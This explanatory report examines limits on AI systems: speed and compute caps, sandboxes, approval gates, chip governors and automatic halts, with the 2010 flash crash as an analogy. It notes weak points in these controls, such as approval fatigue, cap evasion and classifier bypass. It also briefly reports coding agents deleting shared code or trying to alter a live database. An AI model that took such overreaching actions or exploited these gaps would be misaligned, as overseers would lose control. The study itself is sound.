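# Limits on an AI's Speed, Scope and Personality: How They Work and What They Cost

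## What a limiter is and how its cost is counted

A limiter is a deliberate restriction that keeps an AI system from doing all it otherwise could, whatever the system's aims are. It may slow the system down, narrow what it knows or can access, or restrict the personality it shows. Companies already build limiters into their products, and some researchers want far stricter ones for more capable systems.

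A small example of all this is a coding agent, a program that takes an instruction in ordinary language, then reads files, writes code and runs commands. Suppose a developer asks Claude Code, the coding agent of the AI company Anthropic, to replace an outdated software library throughout a project. The agent could probably finish in minutes. But Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* explains that by default the agent may only read, and must ask before it changes a file or runs most commands. If it asks while the developer is at lunch, the work stops until the developer returns. The developer can instead confine the agent to a sandbox, a closed computing environment where it works largely without asking. But the sandbox blocks network access by default, so the agent cannot fetch the new library. Anthropic also trains the agent to ask when a task is ambiguous, which adds more pauses.

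People accept these drawbacks partly because agents sometimes take more initiative than their users want. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes incidents at the company in which one agent misread an instruction and deleted shared copies of code, and another tried to alter a live database. People also want a chance to intervene during long tasks because errors can accumulate. *Evaluating Inference Compute for Generative AI* (2026) models this by compounding an agent's reliability over the length of a task. An agent that gets each step right 99 per cent of the time would then complete 100 steps without an error only about 37 per cent of the time. The paper reports no measurements of its own, and the figure is pessimistic because agents often notice and repair their mistakes.

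### Models, tokens and agents

A model is a computer program that turns inputs into outputs. Developers train a model by running it on huge numbers of examples and repeatedly adjusting its parameters, the numbers that determine how it responds. Inference is running the finished model to get an answer. A language model answers one token at a time. A token is the unit of text the model reads and writes, on average about three quarters of an English word. Every token takes arithmetic, which engineers count in floating-point operations (FLOP). They measure the speed of this arithmetic in FLOP per second (FLOP/s).

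An agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps by using tools such as a browser or a command line. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific assessment by more than 100 experts, adds the condition that an agent works with little or no human oversight. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) requires only that the system have tools that let it act. This looser definition suits this report better because the amount of oversight is one of the things a limiter changes.

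Where a limit is placed also matters. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) distinguishes the model from the AI system, which combines one or more models with other components such as a user interface or a content filter. A company that runs a model on its own servers can put limits in either. If the model is open-weight, anyone can download, run and alter its parameters. The download does not include the filter on the company's server, and a limit inside the model lasts only until someone trains it away.

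### Limiting, aligning and slowing development

A limiter restricts what an AI system can do without changing its aims, whereas alignment makes the system tend to use its abilities as humans intend. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* gives an example. If a password never enters the sandbox, the agent cannot leak it, whether the attempt would have come from a careless user, an attacker or the model's own odd way of pursuing a goal. Training, by contrast, shapes only what the agent tends to do. The distinction is old. *Superintelligence 13*, a reading-group summary of part of the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, contrasts "capability control", which includes the deliberate weakening he calls stunting, with "motivation selection".

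In practice, limiters and alignment overlap. In *Keeping Humans in the Loop*, Schulman (2023) proposed what he called a leash: an AI would ask a human before any consequential step, such as making a large payment or firing an employee, and the human would have to understand the reasons before agreeing. The model itself would enforce the rule. The leash is a limiter because its purpose is to keep the system from doing things it could do, but it works only if the model is aligned well enough to follow it. Refusals and personality traits that come from training are also limiters, and they are only as reliable as that training.

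Schulman offered the leash as an alternative to pausing development. A limit on operating speed applies to a finished model while it runs, whereas a slowdown in development delays the next model. Laboratory leaders and staff mean the latter when they call for a slowdown. A company could train its next model on schedule but run it very slowly, or stop all training but run its present models at full speed. Where AI systems carry out AI research, though, limiting their speed would presumably also delay new models.

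### Three speeds

*Serial speed* is how fast one running copy of a model produces text or reasoning, in tokens per second. Anthropic sells a fast mode that runs the same model at up to 2.5 times the usual output speed, and Anthropic's *Fast mode* page for developers states that intelligence and capabilities do not change. The usual speed is not a limiter, because it is set for cost reasons, but fast mode shows that a provider can set speed separately from ability.

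*Compute rate* is the number of operations per second that a whole AI system performs while running, in FLOP/s. *Evaluating Inference Compute for Generative AI* explains that reading a model's parameters out of memory is slow, so a server handles hundreds of users together and uses each reading for all of them. The system's compute rate may therefore be high even when its serial speed, the rate at which each user receives text, is modest. An agent's finishing time depends on serial speed, because each step has to wait for the one before.

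*Action rate* is the number of steps with outside effects (commands, messages, trades) an AI takes per unit of time. An agent that thinks for an hour and acts once has a low action rate.

A cap on one of these has little effect on the others. In an invented example, an agent writes 100 tokens a second and spends 500 tokens of reasoning on each command, so it issues 12 commands a minute. Its model has 100 billion parameters. By a common rule of thumb, each token takes about two operations per parameter, so one copy uses 2 × 10¹³ FLOP/s.

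| Cap | What it holds down | What it leaves free |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Serial speed: 20 tokens a second per copy | One copy issues a command only every 25 seconds | 100 copies together issue 240 commands a minute |
| Compute rate: 10¹⁵ FLOP/s in total | At most 50 copies run at 100 tokens a second | The owner can run 250 copies at a fifth of the speed, or 500 full-speed copies of a model a tenth the size |
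| Action rate: one command a minute in total | Outside steps fall to a twelfth | A single copy can put 6,000 tokens of reasoning into each command |

Whoever sets the action cap must also decide what counts as one action, because a single command can start a script that deletes ten thousand files.

A slower model usually gives the same answer, only later, unless it is working to a deadline. Developers can improve a model's results by letting it compute for longer before it answers, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls inference-time scaling. If the answer is due in ten seconds, a model running at a fifth of its normal speed can generate only a fifth as many tokens in that time, and its answer may well be worse.

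### Knowledge, answers, reach and manner

A scope restriction limits what an AI knows, will answer, or may reach and change. Suppose a company wants to prevent its coding agent from attacking another firm's computers. It could restrict knowledge by keeping intrusion techniques out of the model's training or removing them afterwards. It could leave the knowledge in place and restrict answers, either by training the model to refuse or by adding a classifier, a separate model that reads requests or replies and blocks those it classifies as forbidden. Or it could restrict reach by running the agent in a sandbox that has no route to the other firm's network, or by adding an approval gate, where the agent must stop until a person permits the next step.

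These restrictions fail in different ways. *Superintelligence 13* objects to limiting an AI's information on the grounds that a capable system may infer the missing knowledge from scraps. A user can phrase a forbidden request so that neither the refusal training nor the classifier catches it. A restriction on reach works however a request is phrased, but it doesn't protect anything inside the boundary or stop a person from reading a dangerous answer and carrying it out by hand.

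A behavioural profile is a stable set of traits, such as warmth, caution or bluntness, that shapes how a model responds. A coding agent that stops to ask for clarification is at least partly cautious. Anthropic found that Claude Code does this more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. A profile becomes a limiter when the developer fixes it, or holds it within a range, so that the model avoids behaviour it could otherwise show. Two agents with the same knowledge and permissions can then differ a good deal in what they attempt.

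### Four costs

How much a limiter helps or hurts depends on what people would do without it. Anthropic makes this point about an automatic checker that approves an agent's commands in the user's place. The checker is much safer for someone who would otherwise switch off every permission prompt, which Claude Code allows, but arguably less safe for someone who reads each prompt carefully. So it is often fair to compare a limit with what people do once a limit annoys them. A strict limit that half its users disable may protect less than a mild one they keep.

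A limiter's most obvious drawback is lost usefulness, because work arrives later, is done worse or never gets done. Anthropic found that Claude Code typically works for about 45 seconds before stopping, so a prompt that waits a minute for an answer can take longer than the work around it. Limits on what an AI can access prevent it from doing some tasks at all. For example, the Claude chatbot runs code in a temporary container on Anthropic's servers, where it can do little damage but can't access the user's own files.

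Prices give a rough idea of what speed is worth to buyers. When fast mode appeared in February 2026, Willison (2026) noted that Anthropic charged six times the normal rate for it, $150 rather than $25 per million output tokens. Fast mode for the later model Claude Opus 5.5 costs $40. These are asking prices, so they don't show how many customers paid them. Anthropic's *Fast mode* guide for Claude Code users recommends ordinary speed for long unattended jobs, which suggests that slowness matters most when somebody is waiting. Schulman described a loss that would grow more slowly. He expected that once regulators could require human approval, every occupation would press for rules to keep AI out of its work, much as the union of New York's subway conductors lobbied to keep conductors on the trains.

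A limiter also changes how people oversee an AI, sometimes for the worse. Approval prompts are meant to put a person in charge of every step, yet users accept about 93 per cent of them. Anthropic calls the result approval fatigue, meaning that people who repeatedly click "approve" stop looking closely at what they approve. The acceptance rate alone cannot prove this, since most actions a coding agent proposes are harmless and should be approved. The change in users' habits over time is more informative. New users let Claude Code run without any approvals in roughly 20 per cent of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions of experience do so in more than 40 per cent. Over a similar period, the share of turns in which users interrupt the agent rises from 5 to around 9 per cent. Anthropic interprets this as a move from checking each step to monitoring the whole. It could also mean that an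 agent with more freedom gives its user more to interrupt, and the data come from one company's product.

A limiter's cost also includes the danger it leaves in place and any new danger it creates. Anthropic's sandbox cut permission prompts by 84 per cent, which relieves tired users, but the agent can still ruin anything in the folder it has permission to edit. Claude Cowork, the company's agent for office work, originally ran entirely inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer sealed off from the real one. This contained the agent but also shut out the security software that companies use to watch their machines, so a customer's security team could no longer see what the agent was doing. Anthropic lets administrators retrieve logs afterwards, but concedes that this is not live monitoring. The virtual machine made damage outside it less likely but misbehaviour inside it harder to notice,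 so counting only the first effect would overstate the protection.

The last cost is disadvantage against rivals who accept no limit. Schulman expected that companies run by AI could operate much faster than companies run by people, and that there would be heavy pressure to drop the limit because it slows things down. *Superintelligence 13* adds that a restricted AI may only delay matters until someone less careful builds an unrestricted one that overtakes it. The same summary acknowledges that this may be too gloomy, since a limited system might be nearly as useful as an unlimited one, or useful enough to help bring about a more stable situation. The size of this cost depends on what competitors do, because a firm that adopts a cap alone could lose the market but would keep about the same position if every competitor adopted it too.

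## Capping how fast an AI computes

The most direct way to keep an AI less capable than it could be is to give it less to compute with. Nick Bostrom counted this as a form of stunting in *Superintelligence* (2014). His definition, which *Superintelligence Safety* (2019) quotes, covers constraints on a system's "cognitive capabilities" and on "its ability to affect key internal processes". John Danaher's summary of the chapter for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies gives the examples of slow hardware, a small memory and a narrow range of data.

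According to Bostrom, a developer who stunts an AI too much gets another piece of dumb software, while one who stunts it too little gets a system clever enough to overcome its handicap. *Superintelligence 13* describes the goal as an AI that is useful but can't improve itself enough to escape its developers' control. Nobody knows in advance how much computation an AI needs to be useful or to improve itself that far, or whether any cap would allow the first and prevent the second.

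The same reading group asked whether the task gets easier or harder because an AI has many abilities at different levels. It may well get easier for limits on knowledge or tools, since a developer can leave an AI good at translation and poor at breaking into computers. Slow hardware slows both abilities, so Bostrom's dilemma applies fully to a compute limit.

Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, adds that if an AI improves itself within days, its operators can't reduce its intelligence as fast as it grows, so they must have contained it beforehand. If the improvement takes years, they also have time to restrict what the system knows and controls, which Luuk considers more effective. But the first case is a reason to set a cap early, and in the second, operators could use both caps and these restrictions.

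### A machine with human limits

*Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity* (Trazzi and Yampolskiy, 2018) proposes basing the limits on the human mind. The aim is to keep an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine with the full breadth of human intellectual ability, at or below the level of an average person. Video game programmers already commonly weakened computer opponents on purpose, for example by making them miss their first shot so that the player would notice the attack in time.

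Their first limit is on storage. They put the brain's capacity at no more than 10¹⁵ bits, assuming that each connection between nerve cells stores one bit. A machine might store information far more concisely than a brain, so they drew the line much lower and called anything above 10 gigabytes unsafe. Compressed, the text of the English Wikipedia took up about 12 gigabytes, and they thought a machine that always carried such a copy would have direct access to all human knowledge. (The paper writes "Gb", which it uses for gigabits elsewhere, but its figure for Wikipedia makes sense only in gigabytes.)

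Ten gigabytes holds a model of 5 billion parameters at two bytes each, or 20 billion if each is compressed to half a byte. Kimi K2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in 2025, has about a trillion parameters, which at one byte each take up a terabyte, a hundred times the limit. The limit would ban the strongest models, but it wouldn't confine the rest to narrow tasks. Models small enough to fit in 10 gigabytes, which people run on laptops, can talk about almost any subject and write working code.

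The reasoning behind the storage limit is also outdated. A model with internet access can consult Wikipedia without storing it, and a small model learns much of its content in training without keeping a copy. Trazzi and Yampolskiy assume that separate restrictions stop the machine from buying computing power online. Their storage limit needs a similar restriction on what the machine can read.

Trazzi and Yampolskiy's second limit is on working memory. People can hold about seven items in mind at once. Their machine would have a short-term store of two or three pointers, each the address of an item in long-term memory. By comparison, Anthropic offers a context window (the text a model can take into account at once) of a million tokens, or roughly 750,000 words. A language model with a human-sized working memory couldn't take in a whole paragraph at once, let alone a large program.

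The third limit slows processing with artificial delays. The brain takes up to a tenth of a second to process a complex image, so the machine should wait a comparable time. For decisions, Trazzi and Yampolskiy suggest a delay modelled on Hick's law, a finding from psychology about how long people take to choose. Its usual form is

T = a + bH, with H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here T is the time the choice takes, a is a fixed time for perceiving and responding, and b is the extra time per bit of entropy. The entropy H measures how uncertain the choice is, based on the probability pᵢ of each option. A choice between two equally likely options has 1 bit of entropy and a choice among 1,024 has 10 bits, so the part of the delay that depends on entropy is ten times as long with 1,024 options.

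A developer could apply Hick's law to a language model fairly easily, because the model computes a probability for every possible next token. But entropy measures uncertainty, and an agent can be confident in a disastrous decision. If it gives a 99 per cent probability to deleting a database and 1 per cent to leaving it alone, the entropy is only 0.08 bits. Excluding the fixed part of the delay, the agent would wait about a twelfth as long as it would when choosing between two equally likely greetings. A delay meant for safety should grow with the damage an action could do, which Hick's law doesn't take into account.

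Trazzi and Yampolskiy also consider limiting the machine to as many operations per second as a brain performs, which Bostrom put at no more than 10¹⁷. They conclude that this wouldn't be enough by itself. Evolution shaped the brain for particular tasks and may have left it inefficient, so a better-designed machine could do more with the same number of operations.

Finally, Trazzi and Yampolskiy list 14 human biases that might make a machine safer. The planning fallacy, people's habit of underestimating how long things take, would spoil its plans for a takeover, though it would presumably spoil its work on users' projects too. Status quo bias would make it content to do nothing. The spotlight effect would make it overestimate how many people are watching, so that it behaves the same under high and low supervision. Confirmation bias would strengthen its belief that it should help people, but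 would strengthen a mistaken belief just as well. They call for caution because some of these biases lead to irrational behaviour, but they report no experiments with any of them. Two years later, in *Artificial Stupidity* (2020), they kept the storage limit and the delays, left out the list of biases, and asked data scientists to collect standard measurements of human limits.

The 2018 paper states four limitations of the whole design:

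- It applies only if developers can build AGI by emulating the parts of a brain with neural networks, and if this approach succeeds first.
- Preventing the machine from improving its own hardware or software may be very hard, and may conflict with keeping it open to correction by people.
- A machine under such heavy constraints may not be able to have general intelligence at all.
- Nobody can build a safe superintelligence, an AI far beyond human ability, from this design.

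The first condition no longer holds. Today's leading models are neural networks, but developers build them by training on huge amounts of data, not by copying the brain part by part. The third worry seems overstated for storage, given what small models can do, but about right for working memory. The fourth matters most to anyone choosing a policy, because the design is useful only to people who are content to stop at human level.

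### A ceiling for the whole system

*Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) proposes a numerical cap on computation that is not based on the human brain. Anthony Aguirre is a physicist and a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from AI. He wants governments to prevent systems that match or exceed the best humans in autonomy, breadth and intelligence simultaneously. Caps on computation are meant to stop AI from becoming too powerful or operating too quickly.

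The chapter *How to not build AGI* caps running systems at 10²⁰ FLOP/s and sets a separate limit on training. Operators would have to report any system above 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, which Aguirre says equals about 1,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or about 100 of its newer B200 chips costing some $5 million. The cap is a hundred times higher, so by the same figures it allows about 100,000 H100s, or 10,000 B200s costing about half a billion dollars. It also equals the computing speed of a thousand human brains, using Bostrom's highest estimate for one brain.

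Defining what counts as one system is harder than setting the number for the cap. Aguirre's *Appendixes* define the "compute causal graph" of an output, such as an answer, as every digital computation that could have changed it. This includes the model's training and the work of any other AI that fed into the answer. The graph goes back only to the point where a person significantly changed the input. The total computation in the graph is the Output Compute. The cap limits the Inference Compute Rate, which is the computation used to produce the next output divided by the time since the previous output.

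These definitions prevent an owner from evading the cap by splitting one large system into a hundred smaller ones that send each other messages. Each message could change the final answer, so all hundred belong to the same graph and count together. Two customers who ask the same model about unrelated matters have separate graphs, because nothing in one conversation affects the other. Read literally, the cap would let a company serve any number of unrelated customers and would limit the company only when copies work together. That seems sensible if the danger is a large coordinated system.

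Aguirre also gives an approximation for a single network that runs steadily, based on the total speed of the cluster of connected chips that runs it. For a chat service, this gives a very different result because thousands of strangers share the cluster. A regulator who can see chips more easily than conversations would probably use the approximation. A popular chatbot could then reach the cap without any of its copies cooperating.

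Enforcement would start in the chips themselves. Aguirre notes that many phones already contain security hardware that accepts only approved software and lets the maker lock a stolen device remotely. AI chips could work in a similar way, each with a secret cryptographic key for signing messages. A "governor", by default the company that sells the chips, would then have several controls:

- *Allow-listed connections.* Each chip connects only to chips on an approved list, which limits how large a cluster can grow.
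- *Metered licences.* The governor permits a certain amount of computation, after which the chip needs a new licence. Withholding the licence turns the model off.
- *A speed limit.* The chip prevents a model from running faster than a set rate. Aguirre suggests that a short list of allowed connections could do this, "or by more sophisticated means".

The governor could also check where a chip is by timing its signed replies. Light travels 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so if a reply arrives within two milliseconds of sending the question, the chip is at most 300 kilometres away.

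In Aguirre's example, the United States would require a remote governor on any tightly connected cluster capable of 10¹⁸ FLOP/s within about a year. An international agency would later receive the usage reports and could raise or lower the cap. He says current chips have what a first version needs, and that software and firmware updates could add many of the requirements. Lasting protection would need changes to later generations of chips. An owner who refuses the updates could therefore keep running older chips outside the governor's control for some years, though those chips would gradually fall behind newer ones.

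### What fits under the cap

The rule of thumb of two operations per parameter for each token counts only active parameters, the ones a model uses for that token. Many recent models use only a small share of their parameters at a time. A model with 10¹¹ active parameters therefore needs 2 × 10¹¹ operations per token, and under the cap it could produce

10²⁰ ÷ (2 × 10¹¹) = 5 × 10⁸ tokens per second.

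One copy that writes 1,000 tokens a second uses 2 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, or 1/500,000 of the allowance. The table gives the same calculation for smaller and larger models.

| Active parameters | Tokens per second under the cap | Copies at 1,000 tokens a second under the cap | Copies at that speed below the reporting threshold |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10¹⁰ | 5 × 10⁹ | 5,000,000 | 50,000 |
| 10¹¹ | 5 × 10⁸ | 500,000 | 5,000 |
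| 10¹² | 5 × 10⁷ | 50,000 | 500 |

These figures are upper limits because slow memory usually keeps servers below their chips' rated speed, and long texts need extra operations that the rule of thumb leaves out. If the regulator counts rated speed, a system at the cap might produce only a fraction of that many tokens.

The cap still allows an enormous amount of computation. A person who speaks 150 words a minute produces a little over three tokens a second, so half a billion tokens a second is as much as 150 million people talking at once. Each of the 500,000 copies would run about 300 times as fast as speech. The cap limits how much thinking the system does in total but barely limits how fast any one copy thinks.

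Lowering the cap doesn't fix this. To hold a single copy of the 10¹¹-parameter model to 20 tokens a second, a regulator would have to limit the whole system to 4 × 10¹² FLOP/s. That is about 1/250 of one H100 by Aguirre's figures, and less than an ordinary gaming computer can do. Keeping an AI's reasoning slow enough for people to follow as it happens requires a direct limit on serial speed. Aguirre's list of chip controls includes a speed limit that might provide this, but he doesn't propose a number of tokens per second.

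Bostrom, whom Trazzi and Yampolskiy quote, distinguishes a speed superintelligence, which does what a human mind can do but much faster, from a collective one, which combines many smaller intellects, and from one that is better at thinking. Aguirre's cap works mainly against the collective kind. It also prevents an owner from running an extremely large model at high speed, though a smaller model may be clever enough. Aguirre concedes that a compute limit is "a somewhat blunt tool" and probably won't prevent an AGI powerful enough to disrupt society unless the limit is quite low. He relies on legal liability and safety regulation for those systems, and on the caps mainly to prevent a runaway to superintelligence.

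### What slower computing delays

The main benefit of a cap is that it delays dangerous work, and one of its main costs is that it delays useful work. Luuk offers a simple way to think about both. In his simulation, an agent makes progress by testing ideas. With probability β it picks the best idea available, and otherwise it picks at random. If a fraction r of the ideas are productive, its chance of picking a productive one is

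π(β) = β + (1 − β)r.

When one idea in ten is productive, an agent with β = 0.9 picks a productive idea 91 per cent of the time, compared with 19 per cent for an agent with β = 0.1. The first agent is therefore about 4.8 times as fast. Its advantage grows as productive ideas get rarer but cannot exceed the ratio of the two β values, which here is 9. In Luuk's six simulated settings, the advantage ranged from 1.8 to 8.9.

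In this model, β stands for how well an agent chooses, so it doesn't directly measure the effect of a speed cap. The time each test takes is more relevant, and Luuk keeps it the same however intelligent the agent is. He made tests take 100 times as long in a simulated physical world as in a digital one. An agent that always chose the best idea finished in 902 units of time in the physical world and 9.4 in the digital one. Luuk stresses that the simulation illustrates his assumptions and is not an empirical model of real AI systems.

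A cap on an AI's speed slows its reasoning but not laboratory work. Suppose a drug project needs 10 days of an AI's reasoning and 100 days of laboratory work. Running the AI at half speed would stretch the project from 110 days to 120, while a software project that consists of 10 days of reasoning would take 20. A cap therefore delays mathematics and software most and laboratory science least. For the same reason, it could considerably slow a cyberattack or an AI's work on its own successor, but it would barely slow a weapons project that spends most of its time in a laboratory.

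Luuk uses his results to argue that governments should restrict what AI systems control and know rather than how intelligent they are, but he admits that lowering β substantially delayed progress in every setting. His stronger objection, which also applies to slower systems, is that a less intelligent system can still do great harm if it has the right instructions and enough access.

Unlike a speed limit, Aguirre's cap would delay only research that needs a very large number of copies at once. On the lost benefits, he argues that tools short of AGI can still speed up medicine and science. That may be true of most applications, but it is less convincing for research that depends on running very many attempts in parallel, because the cap would limit how many can run at once.

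### What buyers pay for speed

Anthropic's prices for its fast modes are the closest thing to a market price for serial speed. For the first fast mode, on Claude Opus 4.6, buyers paid $150 per million output tokens instead of $25, six times the normal price, for answers 2.5 times as fast. The Decoder's *Anthropic's new Claude Fast Mode trades your wallet for speed* lists the same markup for input, $30 per million tokens instead of $5, and higher prices for very long inputs.

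The fast mode soon became cheaper. *Claude Opus 4.8 Fast Mode* quotes Anthropic's launch post, which lists the fast mode for that model at $10 and $50 for the same gain in speed, twice the normal price instead of six times. Vercel, a cloud company that resells access to models, lists the same fast prices for Claude Opus 5.

If a model normally writes 50 tokens a second, a million tokens takes about 5.6 hours at normal speed and 2.2 hours in fast mode. Not counting input, the 3.3 hours saved cost the buyer an extra $125 at the first prices or $25 at the later ones, which is about $38 or $7.50 per hour. An hour of a programmer's time is worth more than either, so fast mode makes sense for an employer whose programmer would otherwise sit and wait, though the time saved may be worth nothing on a job that runs overnight.

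Some buyers would probably lose more under a speed limit than the prices suggest, because a buyer willing to pay $100 an hour still pays only $7.50. The prices also reflect Anthropic's costs. Vercel explains that fast mode gives each request more computing power, and a provider with more chips can offer that for less. The prices also come from only one company, whose customers include many programmers.

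An operator could still offer fast mode under a cap on the whole system's compute. But an operator near the limit would have to choose between serving a few customers fast and serving many at a slower speed, at least if the regulator counted the cluster's rated speed, and the price of fast service would then rise again.

### Intrusion and power over the switch

Enforcing a hardware cap requires monitoring the hardware. Aguirre expects objections about privacy and surveillance and tries to keep the monitoring narrow. Only a few large companies make the relevant chips, and only sizeable clusters would fall under the rules. The governor could receive usage figures without seeing any data or models, and outsiders could inspect the reporting software to check this. He acknowledges that at country level the scheme looks a lot like nationalising computation, but he prefers it to a merger between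 governments and the companies that own the most powerful AI.

These replies deal with spying better than with control. A governor who never sees a customer's data can still shut down the customer's system by refusing a licence, and the smaller the increments, the sooner the shutdown takes effect. That power is useful if the system is dangerous, but a serious threat if the governor is a hostile government or a supplier in a commercial dispute. Aguirre mentions the partial remedy of requiring signatures from several governors, so that no single one decides. This makes abuse harder, but it could also slow agreement on changes in an emergency.

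Another objection is that a cap could wrong the AI itself. *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (2025) describes a hypothetical company that rolls back the abilities of an AI called Emma whenever they grow faster than planned. It would be wrong to stunt a human being for other people's benefit, so the company owes some justification for doing this to Emma. The argument has force only if a system like Emma has interests that matter morally. It also applies more clearly to removing abilities than to slowing them down, since an AI running at half speed keeps all its abilities.

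### How the cap wears out

Advances in hardware and algorithms weaken a compute cap in different ways. Faster chips don't change the number of operations a cap allows, but they let a smaller cluster reach it. In Aguirre's comparison, 100 B200s do the work of 1,000 H100s. Part of that tenfold gain seems to come from using shorter, less precise numbers, so the rule would have to state which precision counts. As clusters at the limit become smaller and cheaper, inspectors have more of them to find. Aguirre cites a study in which the same AI performance cost about 30 per cent less each year. At that rate, a $500 million system would cost about $84 million after five years.

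Better algorithms weaken the cap more, because they get more ability out of each operation. Kimi K2, for example, uses only about 32 billion of its trillion parameters for each token, so it needs about 1/31 of the operations it would need if it used them all. Under Aguirre's cap it could produce about 1.6 billion tokens a second, three times as many as the 10¹¹-parameter model above, although it has ten times as many parameters. A model that used all trillion would probably be more capable, so the saving in computation somewhat overstates the gain.

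The study Aguirre cites found that the computation needed for a given performance at image recognition fell by a factor of 2.5 each year. He warns that if the most capable AI systems improved at the same rate, a computation limit "would not be a useful one for very long". After five years, they would need about 98 times less computation for the same ability. To hold ability constant, the agency would have to lower the cap from 10²⁰ to about 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, the level at which Aguirre would make reporting compulsory. Every system that its owner only had to report in the first year would then be at or above the legal limit. Image recognition is an older and narrower task than what language models do, so the rate for the most capable systems could be much higher or lower.

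Aguirre answers that the agency can lower the cap as algorithms improve, and that governments could switch to rules based on a system's risks or abilities if computation stops being a good guide. He presents the cap as a way to gain time and control over the process. Lowering it every year would be hard, because each reduction would force companies to shrink systems their customers already depend on. A cap set well above present use would meet less resistance at first, but by the time it affected anyone, better algorithms might have made systems under the cap as capable as the ones it was meant to prevent.

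## Limiting how fast an AI acts: rate limits, delays and automatic halts

Better algorithms weaken a cap on computation, but not a cap on how many commands an AI can issue per minute. The cap on commands is meant to give people time to notice a mistake and stop it, and it leaves the AI as clever as before.

The number of actions that AI agents take before anyone stops them is roughly

N = k × r × T

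If k agents misbehave, each taking r actions per second, and people need T seconds to notice and stop them, the agents take k × r × T actions in that time. If T is 600 seconds (ten minutes), an agent that takes 50 actions a second takes 30,000, while an agent limited to one action every ten seconds takes only 60. But a thousand agents under that same individual limit take 60,000, twice as many as the single fast agent. A cap therefore has to apply to all of an owner's agents combined, or the owner can get around it by starting more copies.

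A cap on the whole fleet can slow each agent drastically. If a thousand agents share one action every ten seconds, each acts about once every 2 hours and 47 minutes. An owner could instead let the agents run fast and shorten T. An automatic halt that takes effect within five seconds stops the agent that takes 50 actions a second after at most 250 actions. A fixed budget of 500 actions stops it after ten seconds, even if nobody is watching.

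A rate limit restricts how many actions an agent can take in a given period, but not how much damage each action does. It can't help if an agent's first command deletes the only copy of a database. It helps most when harm builds up through many small steps, such as sending fraudulent messages or corrupting records one at a time.

Slowing an agent can also delay the alarm. If a monitor raises an alarm after 100 suspicious actions, an agent taking 50 such actions a second triggers it after two seconds, while an agent limited to one every ten seconds triggers it after almost 17 minutes. Both have taken 100 actions by then, so the limit reduces the number of actions only after the alarm. If a person then needs ten minutes to respond, the fast agent takes another 30,000 actions and the slow one another 60.

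### When control is slower than the system

*There is plenty of time at the bottom* (2018) describes this problem more generally. Anders Sandberg, then at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, starts from control theory, the study of how to keep a changing system on course. Someone steering a boat who reacts too slowly will turn too far one way, then too far the other. Faster reactions make the boat stable. If the boat speeds up and the reactions don't, it may become unstable again, but if both speed up equally, its stability doesn't change.

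Sandberg calls the difference between the speed of computation and the speed of control a "cybernetic gap". He uses missile flight times to show how much a few minutes matter. A missile takes about 30 minutes to fly between Moscow and Washington, which leaves just enough time to negotiate by telephone. Between Islamabad and Delhi it takes about five minutes, which leaves hardly any time to find out whether the launch was an accident.

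In his account, people can lose control of a fast system in several ways. They may be unable to follow what it is doing or work out a response in time. Its parts may work well separately but behave badly together, or fail to coordinate when they need to. Slowing each agent mainly helps people follow the system and respond in time. It may also help when agents provoke one another, because each must wait before reacting, but it could make coordination worse.

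Society can close the gap by slowing the system or by speeding up control. Sandberg cites mandatory delays on stock exchanges as an example of a speed limit. He treats circuit breakers, which automatically halt trading when prices move too far, as a way to speed up control. A circuit breaker's usefulness depends on its trigger, which may respond to harmless events or miss dangerous ones. He warns that people who rely on a breaker may also feel safe from dangers it doesn't cover.

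Sandberg's paper is conceptual and doesn't measure how well any of these controls work. Financial markets offer better evidence, because computers there have acted faster than people for years and exchanges record what the computers do.

### Five seconds in May 2010

On 6 May 2010, American share indices fell by 5 to 6 per cent within minutes and then recovered almost as quickly. Staff of two market regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), reconstructed this "flash crash" in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010). A mutual fund company had started a program to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. These are futures on the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. The program was set to sell at a rate equal to 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price.

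The selling program had a kind of rate limit, but the limit rose whenever other people traded more. High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, were probably the first buyers. They soon began passing contracts back and forth among themselves, and in 14 seconds they traded over 27,000 contracts while adding only about 200 to their holdings. The regulators' staff found that the program reacted to the higher volume by selling faster. It finished in 20 minutes, whereas the company using it had once needed more than five hours to sell as many contracts. A cap that limits AI agents to a share of total traffic would have the same flaw if the agents produced much of that traffic.

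At 2:45:28 p.m., the Chicago Mercantile Exchange automatically stopped trading in the E-Mini for five seconds. The rule that triggered the pause is meant to prevent a cascade of stop orders, which are standing instructions to sell once the price falls to a certain level. Each sale can push the price low enough to trigger the next one. The CFTC testified after the crash that a pause lets new orders arrive and restore the balance between buyers and sellers. Duffy (2010) told Congress in *Testimony of Terrence A. Duffy* that the price dropped 12.75 points in about half a second before the pause and rose more than 40 points in the three minutes after it.

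The pause probably helped, but one crash isn't enough evidence to tell how much. Terrence Duffy was executive chairman of the exchange's parent company, so he had an interest in crediting its safeguards. By his own account, several firms had also started buying again just before trading stopped. FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash* reports that members of an advisory committee also thought the pause had worked well, but warned that five seconds might be too short after major news.

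Other automatic pauses made the crash worse. Many firms that normally stand ready to buy and sell shares had programmed their systems to stop when prices moved too far, so that staff could assess the situation. Each pause protected the firm that used it, but when many firms stopped or cut back at once, people selling certain shares found almost no buyers. Within 20 minutes, more than 20,000 trades took place at prices at least 60 per cent above or below their level moments earlier, some at a penny a share and others at $100,000.

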